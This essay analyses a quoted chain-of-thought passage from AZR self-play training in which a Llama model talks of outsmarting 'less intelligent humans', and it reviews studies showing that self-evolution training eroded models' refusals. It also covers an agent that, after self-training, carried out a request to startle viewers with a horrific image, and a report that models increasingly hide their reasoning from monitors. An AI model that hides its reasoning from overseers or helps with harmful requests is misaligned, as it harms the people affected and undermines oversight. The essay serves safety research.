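The line about outsmarting humans comes from the second half of a three-sentence passage. The Llama version of AZR wrote it at step 132 of training, in the chain-of-thought part of its response. Zhao and colleagues print the whole passage in a figure near the end of the paper.

The first sentence calls for an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted Python function" whose output is extremely hard to work out from its input, to "keep machine learning models such as Snippi guessing and your peers puzzling". In the lines that spread, which come next, the function is meant "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans" and is "for the brains behind the future".

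"All these groups" refers to the models and peers in the first sentence, who would have to solve the puzzle. Without that sentence, the passage sounds like a plan for dealing with humanity.

### How the quotation lost its first sentence

In the paper's main text, Zhao and colleagues quote only the second and third sentences of the passage, refer readers to the figure for the rest, and do not mention that the passage is about designing a puzzle.

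Several commentators repeated the shorter version or cut it further. The LessWrong post *Absolute Zero: Alpha Zero for LLM* replaced "all these groups of", the words that refer back to the puzzle, with an ellipsis and described the chain of thought as urging the model to outsmart humans. The October 2025 blog post *Absolute Zero: AI That Teaches Itself to Reason, With Zero Data* quoted a similar fragment as a concerning sign. *Quick Cyber Thoughts* (2025) copied the figure's caption almost word for word under the heading "The Safety Problem".

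*「Reasoning, RLVR」论文* drew the most conclusions from the quotation. The blog read it as a sign of power-seeking and took "less intelligent" to mean that the model would give less weight to human welfare. It predicted that such tendencies would grow with the model's abilities unless people supplied feedback. It also described a dilemma, because human feedback is a kind of human data and the method is supposed to use no human data.

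### What the researchers had asked for

The researchers wrote one set of instructions for proposing deduction tasks and another, nearly identical, for abduction tasks. Most of the Llama passage has a counterpart in the deduction version:

| Instructions for the proposer | Llama's chain of thought |
|---|---|
| "design a new and unique Python code snippet" | "Design an absolutely ludicrous and convoluted Python function" |
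| "demands deep algorithmic reasoning" | "extremely difficult" |
| "to deduce the output from the input" | "to deduce the output from the input" |
| the input goes to "a test subject" | "machine learning models such as Snippi" and "your peers" |
| "meant to be an I.Q. test" | "outsmart", "intelligent machines", "less intelligent humans" |

Zhao and colleagues do not say which prompt produced the passage. The deduction prompt is more likely, because it contains the phrase in the third row word for word, while the abduction prompt refers to deducing "one possible input from a given output". However, the two prompts share most of their other wording. Their lists of evaluation criteria also seem to have been swapped, so the abduction prompt includes a request for an output that is hard to predict.

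Both prompts tell the model to start with a plan, including how its program will be challenging and creative. Llama's passage appears where that plan should be, but it is closer to a restatement of the assignment. It begins with a command, "Design", and uses the phrase "your peers", as if the model were assigning the task to someone else.

One reason may be that Llama began as a base model. The researchers' template puts the instructions in a conversation between a user and an assistant, and the model then writes the assistant's thoughts. A base model continues text, and more instructions naturally follow a page of instructions.

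Other proposals in the paper also start by restating the task. In one, the model writes that it needs to create a new Python function, lists the requirements and says the input should go to "a subject" who will deduce the output. The caption does not name the model, but it was probably a Qwen version, since the paper labels its Llama examples. Another proposal calls for "an intelligent problem", and neither includes a boast about beating anyone.

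The prompt does not account for everything in the Llama passage. It does not contain the name Snippi, though its repeated use of the word "snippet" may have suggested the name. It also does not mention peers or rank humans below machines. It does bring up intelligence by calling the puzzle an I.Q. test, and it gives the puzzle-setter someone to defeat.

In AZR, the model itself attempts the tasks it proposes. The proposer gets a higher reward when the solver fails more often, as long as the solver succeeds at least once. Zhao and colleagues describe the relationship between the two roles' rewards as "mildly adversarial", so outsmarting an intelligent machine is a fair description of the proposer's job. The job doesn't involve outsmarting "less intelligent humans", because no human attempts the tasks, and any more worrying interpretation has to rest mainly on those three words.

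### What the researchers claim

Zhao and colleagues call the passage "unexpected and potentially unsafe" and encourage others to investigate what it might imply. They do not claim that the model wanted to outsmart humanity. They list as a limitation that they did not address how to safely manage a system of self-improving components. They conclude that Absolute Zero reduces the need for people to collect tasks but "still necessitates oversight".

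That conclusion is reasonable even without the Llama passage. The passage is much harder to interpret because the paper reports only "several instances" of such text, without a count.

The number of such outputs matters because the model wrote so much. At 384 responses per step, it had produced 50,688 by the end of step 132, half of them proposals. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 1.0 with no cut-off, so the model drew each token at random from its full range of options, including improbable ones. If it wrote something this odd in one proposal out of 10,000, it would have done so two or three times by then. "Several instances" could describe a rate nearly that low or one far higher.

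The paper also doesn't compare the output with Llama's before AZR training, so readers cannot tell whether self-play contributed to the tone. Nor does it show the function that followed, so readers cannot tell whether training made the boast more or less likely. A reinforcement-learning update changes the probability of every token in a response, including the chain of thought. Training therefore made the boast slightly more likely if the function's reward was above the average for proposals of its type, and less likely if the function failed to run.

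Nor do Zhao and colleagues report that the model did anything harmful. The evidence consists of what it wrote before a programming puzzle.

### Exaggeration or drift?

The simplest explanation is that Llama restated its assignment in an exaggerated way. This accounts for the command at the start, the matching phrases and the talk of intelligence, without assuming that the model had any goal beyond the puzzle. It also fits the poor quality of Llama's other writing, such as its garbled reasoning about "cookie". Llama can lose track of a ten-line program, so its statements about its own intentions are not reliable evidence of them.

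The passage could also be an early sign of drift, which would be more worrying. AZR scores the puzzles but not the wording of the reasoning, so if a combative tone happened to go along with harder puzzles, training could unintentionally strengthen the tone too, and no reward would correct it.

The two explanations are compatible, since the prompt could have supplied the content of the passage while training made the tone more common. The same attitude towards humans would be alarming if it appeared in contexts unrelated to creating puzzles, but the paper contains no example of that. On the available evidence, exaggeration better explains what the passage means, though one sample cannot show whether training contributed to it.

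Even a clear statement of intent in a chain of thought would be uncertain evidence. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better able to control what their reasoning shows when asked to.

A few fairly cheap experiments could narrow things down:

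- **Run the untrained model.** Researchers could give the original Llama model the same prompts thousands of times, with the same sampling settings. If it boasts about as often as the trained version, self-play is not the cause.
- **Change the wording.** They could remove "I.Q. test" and "test subject" from the prompts. If the trained model then stops writing about outsmarting people, the prompt was largely responsible. If it continues, or does the same while solving tasks or answering ordinary questions, the case for drift becomes much stronger.
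- **Count across training.** A steady rise in such passages from the first step to the last would suggest that training encouraged them. A few scattered cases would suggest chance.

The training logs that the group released could be a starting point for the count, if they cover the Llama run in enough detail.

### Tests of whether self-play weakens safety

Other researchers have measured whether AZR training makes models less safe. They tested whether the models would help people with harmful requests, but not whether the models had hostile aims of their own.

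Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested four of the models the Absolute Zero team released, along with their base models. All four were Qwen models, so the results do not cover the Llama version. The researchers gave each model harmful requests without using tricks to get around its safeguards, and used other AI models to judge the answers. The table shows the percentage of safe answers before and after AZR training. For RedCode-Gen, which asks for malicious code, it shows the percentage of refusals.

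| Starting model | HarmBench (400 requests) | HEx-PHI (300) | SALAD-Bench (about 21,300) | RedCode-Gen (160) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

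All 14 comparisons went the same way. Some of the differences are small, such as the 7B model's drop of eight answers on HEx-PHI. The SALAD-Bench results are much harder to attribute to chance, because a drop of 6.2 points there means about 1,300 more unsafe answers.

Refusals fell most sharply on RedCode-Gen, where the 7B coding model refused about 50 of the 160 requests before self-play and one afterwards. But a refusal on this test means declining to write any code, and the model had just gone through hundreds of AZR training steps that rewarded it for writing code on request. The judge also scores irrelevant or incorrect code above a refusal, so the refusal rate does not show how much of the new code would work as malware.

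Shao and colleagues also repeated AZR training on the two 7B models for 200 steps and ran HarmBench every ten steps. The share of safe answers tended to fall as training went on, so no single bad update caused the decline.

To look for a cause, the researchers examined the puzzles and solutions the 7B coding model had trained on and found nothing harmful in them. They then collected the problems it had solved correctly and trained a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate those solutions. This lowered the share of safe answers from 70.5% to 52.25%, while self-play had lowered it only to 63.5%.

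Shao and colleagues suspect that the pressure to optimise for a task is a root cause, and they connect the result to earlier findings that harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. The result also counts against blaming self-play in particular, since ordinary imitation of the same material was worse. A further test would compare AZR with reinforcement learning on human-written coding questions, which might cause a similar decline.

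Part of the decline in these results could also reflect greater competence rather than a loss of restraint. The models started as base models, which have not had the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Some of their "safe" answers may have been confused or useless, and AZR made the models much better at giving usable answers.

*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) largely avoids this problem because it used instruction-tuned models, which developers have already trained to follow requests and decline some of them. The models, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, at first refused 96–99% of the harmful requests. The researchers then trained them for 500 steps with either Absolute Zero or another self-training method, EVOL-RL. The refusal rate fell by about 15 to 20 percentage points in the first 200 steps and ended at around 70–75%.

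This is better evidence that self-training can weaken a model's existing safeguards. The paper calls the loss "an inherent risk of unconstrained self-evolution", which is a rather strong claim to base on two training methods. A model that still refuses about seven in ten harmful requests has also kept most of its safeguards. But if a developer applied AZR to a finished chatbot, these numbers would be a good reason to retest it before release.

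The effect also appeared outside puzzles when Shao and colleagues tested SEAgent, a system that learns to operate a computer by practising on increasingly difficult tasks suited to its current abilities. In one example, a user asked for help putting a horrific picture into a normal video to startle viewers on social media. The original agent refused, but the self-trained one began editing. Across a set of risky computer tasks, the agent's rate of completing the unsafe action rose from 39.5% to 55.3% after self-training. The rate rose in eight of ten categories, stayed at zero in one and fell in the other.

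*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) extends the concern to models that learn repeatedly from their own outputs.

Some of the damage seems repairable. Shao and colleagues trained the 7B model after self-play on 1,000 pairs of answers chosen to teach safer behaviour. Its HarmBench score rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, recovering nearly three quarters of the loss. But the repair needed an outside dataset and human supervision, which brought back the dilemma that the "Reasoning, RLVR" paper had described.
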